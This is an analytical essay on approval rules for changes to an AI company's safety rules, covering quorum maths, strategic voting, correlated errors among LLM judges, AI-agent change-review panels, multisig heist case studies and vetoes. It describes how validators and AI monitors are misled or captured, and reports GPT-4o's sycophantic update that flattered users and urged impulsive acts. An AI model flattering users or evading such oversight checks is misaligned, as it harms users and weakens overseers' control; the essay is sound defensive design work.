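If the company required unanimous approval, it would block almost every harmful change but also two out of three good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to approve a harmful change compared with rejecting a good one, and on what share of proposed changes are harmful.

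Consider raising k from 2 to 3. This stops the harmful changes that would have received exactly two approvals, which is 7.3 per cent of them. It also blocks the good changes that would have received exactly two, which is 5.1 per cent. Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful one through, and B the cost of blocking a good one. The increase pays if

h × H × 0.073 > (1 − h) × B × 0.051

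Going from 2 to 3 approvals is worthwhile only if the ratio of hH to (1 − h)B is above about 0.7. Going from 3 to 4 requires a ratio above 25, and going from 4 to 5 requires one above 910. The threshold is 36 times as high for each further approval. The next table gives the best k for various cases.

| Cost of passing a harmful change, compared with blocking a good one | 1% of proposals harmful | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
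|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 times | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 times | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An intermediate quorum does well across much of the table, which is useful because nobody will know the size of the losses to within a factor of ten. Unanimity is best only in the bottom right-hand corner, where harm is very severe and half of the company's proposals are harmful, but a voting rule won't solve the problems of a company with that record.

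The probabilities here are invented. A company could estimate real ones by adding deliberately flawed changes to the queue and counting how many each validator approves. The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the type of change. If a filter is letting through instructions for making a pathogen, blocking a repair may be more dangerous than approving a flawed one, so it makes sense to require fewer approvals for changes that tighten the rules than for changes that loosen them.

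The figures also assume that the company submits a harmful change only once. If it submitted the same change 20 times and the validators judged it afresh each time, the chance of the change passing a 3-of-5 rule at least once would be about 16 per cent. In practice validators would remember the change, but they might not recognise a reworded version. The approval rule could require the company to list earlier refusals with each new proposal.

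### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that several fallible judges can be more reliable than one goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, an odd number of people vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each person has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time, a majority of five 84 per cent and a majority of eleven 92 per cent.

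If validators vote independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be right, because the share of correct votes settles near 70 per cent and is less likely to fall below half. The effect reverses when each validator is wrong more often than right. If each of five validators is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 32 per cent of the time, so consulting all five is worse than asking one. This could happen if most of the validators had no expertise in the relevant subject, such as the pathogen questions that a filter has to catch.

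Independent votes are hard to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their votes statistically independent, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. If five validators all rely on one misleading test report, they will probably all be wrong.

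Applying the theorem separately to each set of circumstances does not rescue it. Given a particular test report, the validators' judgments may well be independent, but some reports will be misleading, and in those cases each validator is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "fundamental tension between independence and competence". It rejects the conclusion that a huge group is infallible, but holds that the more modest claim, that larger groups do better, is defensible on weaker assumptions.

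The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether a relaxed filter lets through more dangerous responses, but whether an assistant should volunteer politically incorrect claims, as xAI's prompt told Grok to do in July 2025, is at least partly a dispute about values. On such questions, a high quorum can show that people with different outlooks accept a change, but the theorem doesn't make their agreement evidence that the change is correct.

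### Strategic voting under unanimity

The analysis so far assumes that validators vote on their own evidence, whatever the approval rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why they might not. It studies criminal juries that must be unanimous to convict, and finds that this requirement can make wrongful convictions more likely. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds here to approving a harmful change.

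Under a 5-of-5 rule, a validator's vote changes the outcome only when the other four approve. Suppose that each validator runs a private test that is right 70 per cent of the time, that half of all proposals are harmful, and that the validators consider approving a harmful change and rejecting a safe one equally bad. Suppose also that the outside evaluator's test indicates that a change is harmful. If the other four validators approve the change, and they are following their tests, then four tests indicate that it is safe and only the evaluator's indicates that it is harmful. The probability that the change is harmful is then 7 per cent, so the evaluator should approve it.

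The other four can reason in the same way. But if everyone approved regardless of their tests, the approvals would carry no information, and each validator would do better to follow their own test. In equilibrium, where no validator can do better by voting differently, a validator in this example whose test indicates harm still approves 58 per cent of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that the rule blocks a good change |
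|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, each validator follows their own test | 16% | 16% |
| 5-of-5, each validator follows their own test | 0.24% | 83% |
| 5-of-5, validators vote strategically | 18% | 49% |

With strategic validators, unanimity is worse than 3-of-5 on both counts. The 3-of-5 rule does not create the same temptation, because a vote matters only when the other four split two against two, and each validator's own test is a sensible way to break that tie. As the unanimous group grows, the chance that a harmful change passes rises from 18 per cent towards 23 per cent. This chance never approaches zero, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper, calls the "Jury Paradox". Requiring more votes to convict, in order to protect the innocent, can make wrongful convictions more likely.

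How much this matters depends on how strongly validators dislike blocking a good change. If they think passing a harmful change is nine times as bad as blocking a good one, then under unanimity a validator whose test result is worrying approves only about 5 per cent of the time. Only 0.4 per cent of harmful changes then pass, compared with about 1 per cent under 3-of-5 if validators are equally cautious and strategic. The paradox is therefore mainly a danger where validators are under pressure to avoid delaying the product, as a company's own safety lead might be.

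Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) objected that the model leaves out two features of real trials. A real jury that disagrees usually produces a mistrial, after which the prosecution may try again, whereas in the model one dissenting vote acquits the defendant for good. Jurors also talk before they vote. Coughlan showed that with either feature added, jurors can generally do no better than to vote honestly, and unanimity then protects the innocent as its supporters expect. With discussion, this result holds only if jurors have fairly similar standards of proof.

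Both features would probably be present among validators. A company whose change is refused can come back with better evidence, so a refusal often only delays the change. If the validators share their test results before voting, each already knows what the other four found and doesn't have to infer it from their approvals.

Feddersen had doubts about this second reply, saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*). People who want different outcomes have reasons to slant what they tell one another, and five institutions chosen for their different interests are likely to differ more than twelve jurors do. The safety lead might play down a bad result, and the civil-society body might exaggerate one. Requiring each validator to hand over its full test data before anyone votes would be safer than relying on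 conversation.

Laboratory evidence partly supports each side. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* put people in groups of three or six and gave them a decision like a jury's, under majority rule or unanimity, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Yet the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule. So people do seem to vote strategically, but that may not be enough to cancel the protection that a high quorum gives.

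### When some validators always approve or always refuse

An attacker who controls a validator can choose its verdict whatever the evidence. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) simulates this case. The paper presents a language for specifying how people and AI agents should work together on software, including which validators must check a task before it goes ahead. The validators are programs that each return a verdict of pass, warn or blocker. A single blocker stops the task regardless of the other verdicts. If there are no blockers, the approval rule determines whether enough validators have passed the task.

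Prifti and colleagues first measured the trade-off between letting through bad tasks and refusing good ones, using three honest validators that were right half the time. Requiring unanimity let through 1.6 per cent of bad tasks and refused 87.6 per cent of good ones. A majority rule let through 6.1 per cent and refused 64.9 per cent. When one approval was enough, the figures were 10.5 and 52.5 per cent. In the earliest runs, all the rules had given identical results because a bug counted warnings as approvals. Human validators could cause the same problem by approving "with reservations", so the approval rule should define in advance how to count such an answer.

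Prifti and colleagues tested the attack with five validators. Between zero and five of them gave the same verdict every time, and the honest ones were correct 70% of the time. The team ran 20,000 trials for each combination.

When the compromised validators always passed the task, requiring unanimity let through the fewest bad tasks. The rate was below 1 per cent with two compromised validators, 2.2 per cent with three and 14.8 per cent with four. The majority rule let through 2.2 per cent with only two compromised validators, and the rule that needed only one pass let through 0.8 per cent with one.

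That last figure is surprisingly low for such a lax rule. It is almost exactly 0.3⁴, the chance that four honest validators with an accuracy of 0.7 all fail to raise a blocker. The protection in the simulation therefore comes mostly from the blockers, which give every validator a veto, and little comes from the number of passes required.

The veto is also the weak point, because a single compromised validator that always raised a blocker stopped every good task under all the rules. Prifti and colleagues conclude that no rule resists both attacks. This is true of their system, but a plain k-of-n rule without vetoes can partly resist both. The next table uses the earlier five-party example, in which honest validators wrongly approve a harmful change with probability 0.1 and rightly approve a good one with probability 0.8.

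| Compromised validators | Harmful change passes if they always approve: 3-of-5 | The same: 5-of-5 | Good change fails if they always refuse: 3-of-5 | The same: 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.001% | 5.8% | 67% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.01% | 18% | 100% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.1% | 49% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With one compromised validator, the 3-of-5 rule still works tolerably, both for blocking harmful changes and for passing good ones. With two, the rule still satisfies the inequalities, but a harmful change that both approve passes if just one honest validator approves it by mistake, and a good change that both refuse needs the approval of all three honest validators. The claim that the rule "tolerates two dishonest validators" is therefore much weaker than it sounds. A company that seriously expects two should look for more validators. With a 4-of-7 rule and the same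 error rates, two that always approve would get a harmful change through 8 per cent of the time, and two that always refuse would block a good one 26 per cent of the time.

Prifti and colleagues defend the blocker by arguing that a wrongly stopped task is visible, whereas a bad task that passes may do damage unnoticed. The log shows which validator stopped the task and why, so a person can settle the dispute. This is a good argument for software teams, which have a manager who can do that. But only the company is above the five validators, and if it can settle every dispute, it regains sole control of the rules.

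## When several approvals are really independent

The figure of 0.86 per cent for a harmful change under a 3-of-5 rule assumes that the five validators make their mistakes separately. Suppose instead that for 2 per cent of harmful changes something misleads all five at once, such as a test report that wrongly shows the change to be safe. Those changes pass under any quorum. The other 98 per cent pass as often as before, so the total is

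0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 = 0.028

or about 2.8 per cent, and the shared cause accounts for seven in ten of the harmful changes that pass.

| Approval rule | Harmful changes that pass if errors are independent | The same with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding validators or raising the quorum brings the total closer to 2 per cent but never below it. Halving the shared cause to 1 per cent would lower the 3-of-5 figure to 1.8 per cent, which is lower than is possible with nine validators and the shared cause still at 2 per cent.

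Shared causes can enter in four ways, so independence has four parts:

- *custody*: nobody else can use a validator's key;
- *evidence*: validators learn about a change by different routes;
- *judgement*: they do not have the same blind spots;
- *interests*: they do not depend on the same party for money or position.

Shared interests lead to capture, in which a validator stops trying to get the answer right. The other three can cause validators to fail even when they are all doing their best.

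### Separate custody of keys

In March 2022, attackers took about $625 million from the Ronin bridge, which held customers' money while they used matching tokens on Ronin, the blockchain of the online game Axie Infinity. The bridge had nine validators, each a computer with its own key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.

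The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, the attackers deceived one employee with a targeted message and used that person's access to reach all four keys. They got the fifth signature through the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a rush of new users in November 2021. The two stopped using the arrangement in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days after it happened, when, as Blockworks reports, a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not.

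The 5-of-9 rule seemed to require an attacker to break into at least two organisations. Once the Axie DAO had granted its permission, breaking into one was enough. The security of custody therefore depends on how many separate break-ins an attacker needs to get k signatures. No single organisation should have access to more than k − 1 keys, including through permissions that others have granted it.

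Ronin responded by adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months. Unlike in the table above, adding validators could help a good deal here, as long as new organisations held the new keys. If a majority of 21 validators had to approve, an attacker with Sky Mavis's four keys would still need seven more.

Splitting a key among many holders does not protect it from a flaw they all share. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a theft from a service with 150 validators, each supposed to hold only a share of the signing key. Signing required 100 of them, and the service replaced the key every three days, yet the thief's transaction carried a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but did not publish the explanation. It seems unlikely that anyone broke into 100 separate places. If the validators all ran the same software,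 as members of one network often do, a single bug might have been enough to expose the key.

Custody is probably the easiest part of independence to check. Each of the five validators could publish who can operate its signing device, who maintains it, and when any delegated permission expires. The company would be in Sky Mavis's position or worse if it supplied and managed all five devices.

### Separate evidence

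On 21 February 2025, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing to steal any signing keys. Bybit kept part of its funds in a wallet that required approval from three of six signers, and its staff reviewed transactions on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, North Korean operatives had got into the supplier's systems and altered the page for Bybit's wallets only. The page showed the signers a routine transfer to the right destination. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains that the transaction they actually signed gave the attackers complete control of the wallet. The attackers emptied it of $1.46 billion in less than three minutes.

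All three signatures in the Bybit hack were genuine. Requiring all six signers to approve would probably not have stopped it, because the other three would have looked at the same page. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers also check each transaction with a separate program on a separate secure computer, and compare byte by byte the hash it calculates with the one on their signing device.

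An AI company could mislead its validators in the same way without any hacker. Suppose its review page summarises version 42 as "clearer wording for laboratory questions". Each validator's computer may calculate the correct hash, but a validator who reads only the summary has approved a text they never saw. The damage would be the same whether the company wrote the summary carelessly or dishonestly.

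In a 2026 case, there was also a delay between approval and use. On 1 April, attackers seized the administrative powers of the Security Council of Drift, a cryptocurrency trading project, and took about $280 million (Bloomberg, *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi*, 2026). They had prepared for months. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, they went to industry conferences, helped to fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own so that their later requests would seem routine. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* says they then got signers to approve hidden authorisations in advance. A transaction on Drift's blockchain normally expires after about 90 seconds, but Crowell & Moring note that the attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely.

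The signed rule file for the five-party assistant would also need protection against stale approvals. The version number blocks replay only once a newer version is live, so if the company held back three signatures on version 42, they would remain usable for months. By then the model might be far more capable than the one the validators had in mind. The file should carry an expiry date that the serving system checks before it loads anything.

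The theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 was larger than all of these, but no group of people approved it. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that the exchange signed customer withdrawals automatically, for speed, and that its own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote. A validator program that approves any correctly formatted request would be no better than Binance's signing system.

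A limit like the one for keys can apply to evidence. No single source, such as one test report, should be the sole basis for more than k − 1 approvals, or two under a 3-of-5 rule.

### Separate judgement in language models

Validators with secure keys and good evidence can still misread that evidence in the same way. Most recent measurements of shared errors concern language models, because researchers can ask hundreds of them the same questions. The results matter even if every validator is a person, since people will probably use models to help read long rule files and thousands of test answers.

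*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. In the second set, which offered more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Validators asked to use different brands may therefore still use the same model.

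Some of this agreement is expected, because a good multiple-choice question has one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement between accurate models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band.

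Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). If a company used a model to draft a rule change, validators who checked it with a similar model might be too lenient.

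For a vote on whether to approve, the important figure is how often validators are wrong on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For n judges with average correlation r, it is

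n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges at 0.39 come to 2.2 votes, and five to about two. No number of judges at that correlation can exceed 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Choosing one model from each family did not help, and the most closely correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike.

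The test is biased towards a pessimistic result in one respect, because some of the sentences are ambiguous and a model that disagreed with most people was not necessarily wrong. But even on the questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Copies of a single model do even worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies forecasting together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint accuracy was 67.6 per cent, no better than the 70.2 per cent that one copy achieved alone.

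Mixing models helps less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false statements. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. The reason is that the chance of both being wrong depends on their individual error rates as well as on the correlation:

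p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. If two validators each approve 10 per cent of harmful changes, both approve the same harmful change 4.2 per cent of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 3.3 per cent when it is 0.26. Lowering each error rate from 10 to 8 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, also gives 3.3 per cent. Using slightly more competent validators may therefore reduce joint errors as much as using validators that differ more from each other.

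By the same formula, the 2 per cent shared cause implies a correlation of only about 0.15 between any two of the five validators, well below what Gorbett and Kohli measured. Language models acting as validators would probably be more correlated than the example assumes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment from software, in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, the gain from combining models was less than half of what would be expected if the models were independent, and depended mostly on which models the researchers combined. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update. That seems wise, since most of the models in these studies are now old, and the trend Kim and Goel found suggests that their successors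 are more alike.

People may do better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions. But this estimate comes from drawing answers at random from the pool of 100, which removes any blind spots particular people share. Five specialists who trained in the same field and read the same papers would probably be less independent.

### Habitual approval and deference to earlier votes

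Human validators get used to approving requests. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly. The paper offers no measurements, but the Drift attackers evidently expected something similar when they spent months making their requests look routine.

Even moderate carelessness would make a quorum much less reliable. If each of the five validators approves one change in five without reading it, and otherwise wrongly approves harmful changes 10 per cent of the time as before, each now approves 28 per cent of harmful changes. The chance that a harmful change passes a 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.86 per cent to 14 per cent, even if the validators skip changes independently of one another. If they all skip the same ones, perhaps because the company sends a large batch before a product launch, the chance is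 21 per cent. Sending validators fewer and more important changes may therefore protect the rules better than requiring more signatures.

A validator may also approve because others already have, which can be rational. Suppose the validators in the jury example, whose private tests are each right 70 per cent of the time, vote in turn and see the earlier votes. If the first two approve, the third can infer that both their tests indicated safety. Even if the third's own test indicates harm, the evidence is two to one in favour of safety, so the third approves. The fourth and fifth learn nothing from that vote, so they also approve, whatever their own tests indicate. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

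Under a 3-of-5 rule, voting in turn lets through 18 per cent of harmful changes, compared with 16 per cent for separate votes, if validators follow their own test whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. The gap widens in larger groups. With eleven validators and a majority needed, voting in turn would let through 16 per cent and separate voting 8 per cent. Voting in turn also makes unanimity a much weaker sign of safety. In a group of five, all the validators would approve a harmful change 9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.24 per cent if they voted separately.

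### Semantic Quorum Assurance

A system built by He and Yu selects validators partly for their differences. It checks changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems, such as opening a firewall or deleting old backups. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what it observed. The system scores how much harm the change could do and chooses two, four or seven AI validators accordingly. Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, with instructions and data to match.

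The system applies the *diversity constraint* when it assembles the panel. It estimates the correlation between each pair of validators' errors, using their past mistakes on a set of practice cases. It then adds validators one at a time, starting with those it rates highest for the type of change, and skips any whose correlation with a member already chosen exceeds a limit. The limit is stricter for riskier changes. The system also limits how many validators can share a model family or role. If no panel satisfies all the limits, the system rejects the change or escalates it.

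The validators work in isolation, without network access, and sign votes that include the hashes of the change and of the evidence. The system weights each approval by the validator's past reliability, and validators in critical roles can veto the change. Before making the change, a separate program repeats the panel selection to confirm that the votes came from the right panel, so that nobody can substitute one more likely to approve.

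He and Yu tested the system on invented scenarios, including 120 unsafe ones run five times each. It approved the unsafe change in about two of those 600 trials (0.3 per cent) and wrongly rejected 3.1 per cent of the safe changes.

| Arrangement | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% |
| Panel of copies of one small model | 21.0% |
| Full system with generic roles | 14.8% |
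| Full system without the diversity constraint | 6.9% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% |
| Full system | 0.3% |

The comparison with the panel of copies exaggerates the value of diversity. The panel consisted entirely of copies of a small, fast model, whereas the full system could also use two leading general-purpose models, so some of the difference between 21.0 and 0.3 per cent is due to ability. A panel of copies of one of the leading models would have been a fairer test.

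He and Yu also simulated what would happen if the validators' errors became more correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the system approved 0.8 per cent of unsafe changes. At a correlation of 1, when the validators are not independent at all, it approved 8.4 per cent, which was still much better than an agent reviewing its own work. More than half of the improvement over self-review seems to come from the validators being more capable or better briefed, and the rest from their independence.

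The jump to 14.8 per cent with generic roles is perhaps the most useful result for human validators, because it suggests that telling each validator what to look for matters a great deal. In the five-party example, the outside evaluator could concentrate on dangerous answers, the civil-society body on people the assistant might treat unfairly, and the safety lead on whether the change works as described.

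The very low error rate may not carry over to AI safety rules. The scenarios came from templates with definite conditions, such as whether a working backup remained, and He and Yu left the ambiguous ones out of their main results. It is often ambiguous whether a relaxed pathogen filter is safe. A company also cannot pick a new panel of institutions for every change, although it could apply a diversity constraint when it first appoints them. To measure how correlated the validators' errors are, it would need many deliberately flawed test changes. Two validators who each miss 10 per cent of flaws would both miss about one flaw in 100 if their errors were independent, and about four in 100 if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. It would take several hundred test changes to tell the difference reliably.

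### What validators should receive, and when to reveal their votes

Each validator's own computer should compare the copy of version 41 it already has with the proposed version 42 and show the validator exactly which lines differ. A comparison made by the company could mislead all five validators, as the page that Bybit's signers trusted misled them. If the change also affects a filter or a tool permission in another file, the comparison should cover that file too.

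Validators also need the full test results, including every question, both versions' answers and the marking method. An average score could hide three dangerous answers among a thousand harmless ones. For the pathogen filter, the most informative part would be the questions that version 41 refused and version 42 answered.

The third requirement is a way to rerun the tests and add new ones. The outside evaluator and the government institute could each test both versions with questions the company had not seen, ideally on computers the company does not run. Under the limit of k − 1 approvals for any one source, a 3-of-5 rule requires only enough separate testing that no three approvals depend on the same results. This avoids the expense and delay of five complete sets of tests.

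Gorbett and colleagues offer a simple check for validators who use AI to judge the answers. They ask each model to judge a statement and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so validators can catch the error without knowing the correct answer. The check misses a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, and such errors were common.

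Votes should stay sealed until all are in, to prevent cascades, and the hash function makes this easy. Each validator writes down "approve" or "refuse" together with a long random number, and publishes the hash of the two. Without the random number, anyone could calculate the hashes of both possible answers and see which one matched. When all five hashes are public, or a deadline has passed, the validators reveal what they wrote so that everyone can check that no vote has changed. Those who approved release their signatures only after this step. Otherwise the company could collect the safety lead's signature first and show it to the trustee.

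Discussion before a decision can improve validators' judgement. If the evaluator has discovered that the relaxed filter fails in Portuguese, the other four should know before they decide. Discussion may also save good changes that validators would have refused because of a misunderstanding. But it also gives the most confident or senior person a chance to persuade the others.

Suppose, as a rough example, that discussion halves each validator's rate of wrong approvals from 10 to 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, a 3-of-5 rule would then let through 0.12 per cent of harmful changes instead of 0.86 per cent. That gain disappears if there is more than a 0.7 per cent chance that discussion persuades all five to approve a harmful change, and few committees could be confident of staying below that level.

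The validators can get much of the benefit of both discussion and independent judgment by sharing facts before the vote and opinions after it. Everyone would see the Portuguese result and could question the evaluator about it, but nobody would say how they planned to vote until the sealed votes were opened. If the result was close, they could argue and vote again. When a change loosens the rules, any validator who switches from refusal to approval should state in writing which new fact or argument persuaded them. The log should keep both votes, because a change that went from one approval before the discussion to five after it deserves closer review.

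## Vetoes, emergency changes and amendments to the approval rule

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a change that one validator refuses still takes effect if three of the others approve it. A *veto* would let that validator stop the change whatever the other four decided. Without vetoes, stopping a change under a k-of-n rule takes a *blocking group* of n − k + 1 validators, or three of the five here. Advice is weaker than a vote, because the person who decides can go ahead despite an adviser's objection.

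OpenAI received advice of this kind before it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and has since called the launch "the wrong call".

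Giving OpenAI's testers a veto might not have stopped the launch. Some of them were more worried about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. A tester would have had to block the update because of a feeling, despite good test scores and satisfied users. A tester willing to do that would probably block many harmless updates too. A right to delay the launch might have worked better. If a tester's objection had held up the launch until somebody investigated it, OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, which its launch process did not measure at the time.

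OpenAI instead promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user metrics look good. The tests that could already block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The change also gives the testers' advice more weight, but the company still makes the decision.

### How much power a veto gives

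The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a party's vote is decisive. The calculation starts with a list of every combination of parties whose approval would pass a change. A party is decisive in a combination if the change would fail without that party's approval. Its index is its share of all the decisive votes across these combinations.

Suppose party A has two votes, parties B, C and D have one each, and a change needs three votes.

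| Parties that approve | Votes | Decisive parties | Decisive parties if A has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and one other (3 combinations) | 3 | Both | Both |
| A and two others (3 combinations) | 4 | A | A |
| All four | 5 | None | A |
| B, C and D | 3 | B, C and D | The change fails |

Without a veto, A is decisive six times and each of the others twice, which makes twelve in all. A therefore holds 1/2 of the power and the others 1/6 each, so A has three times the power of each other party with twice the votes. If A also has a veto, it is decisive seven times and each of the others only once, so A's share rises to 7/10 and each of the others' shares falls to 1/10.

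In the five-party example, each validator has 20 per cent of the power under a plain 3-of-5 rule. Giving the government institute a veto raises its share to 11/23, or 48 per cent, and leaves each of the others with 13 per cent. The veto also makes changes less likely to pass. Of the 32 ways in which five validators can vote, 16 pass a change under the plain rule, 11 with one veto and 7 with two. If all five have a veto, only a unanimous vote passes a change.

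The index treats all those combinations as equally likely and does not account for whether anybody votes correctly. The next table uses the error rates from the earlier examples, in which each validator independently approves 10 per cent of harmful changes and 80 per cent of good ones.

| Approval rule | Harmful changes that pass | Good changes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 3-of-5, one validator has a veto | 0.52% | 22% |
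| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 26% |

Giving a veto to a validator who is no better than the others blocks almost as many good changes as requiring a fourth approval, but lets through about ten times as many harmful ones. A veto works better when its holder has special knowledge. If the outside evaluator wrongly approves only 1 per cent of harmful changes and rightly approves 95 per cent of good ones, the plain 3-of-5 rule would pass 0.42 per cent of harmful changes and block 3.5 per cent of good ones. With a veto for the evaluator, those figures would be 0.05 and 7.6 per cent. This favours limiting a veto to its holder's area of expertise, so that the evaluator could veto changes concerning dangerous abilities but not those concerning the assistant's tone.

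The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term *veto players* for parties that must agree to a change. He argued that policy changes less when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. However, according to reading notes on Tsebelis at adambrown.info, an extra veto player makes no difference if the existing ones already block every change the new one would reject.

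A filter setting shows both effects. Suppose the filter blocks 70 per cent of borderline questions about pathogens. The safety lead prefers 40 per cent and the trustee 50, and each party accepts any figure closer to its preference than 70 is. If the safety lead and the trustee both have vetoes, they can agree on anything between 30 and 70. Adding a veto for the government institute, which prefers 60, narrows the range to between 50 and 70. The evaluator, which prefers 55, would accept anything in that range, so giving it a veto as well doesn't change the range. But if the civil-society body, which prefers 75, also gets a veto, the filter stays at 70.

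Tsebelis's claim is about the amount of change, so it gives no reason to expect vetoes to prevent bad changes in particular. A safety configuration can also become less safe even if nobody edits it. A filter that was strict enough for last year's model may be too weak for a more capable one, and any one veto player can then block a stricter filter.

### Options for updating shared rules on AI chips

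In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) worked through this problem for international rules on AI. They propose a small processor, built into each AI chip, that enforces rules agreed between states. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. The manufacturer would store their public keys in the processor, which would install new rules only with the right signatures. An appendix compares ways of arranging the approvals, each of which solves one problem but creates another.

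| Option | Problem it addresses | Problem it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign | One group writes rules that serve its own politics | The approver who tolerates the most risk sets the level of restriction, and agreement is slow |
| A supermajority must sign | A single approver blocks new rules | The others can combine against a state that lacks the votes to block them |
| Rules expire and the chips then lock | Users stay on outdated rules | If talks fail, every chip stops working |
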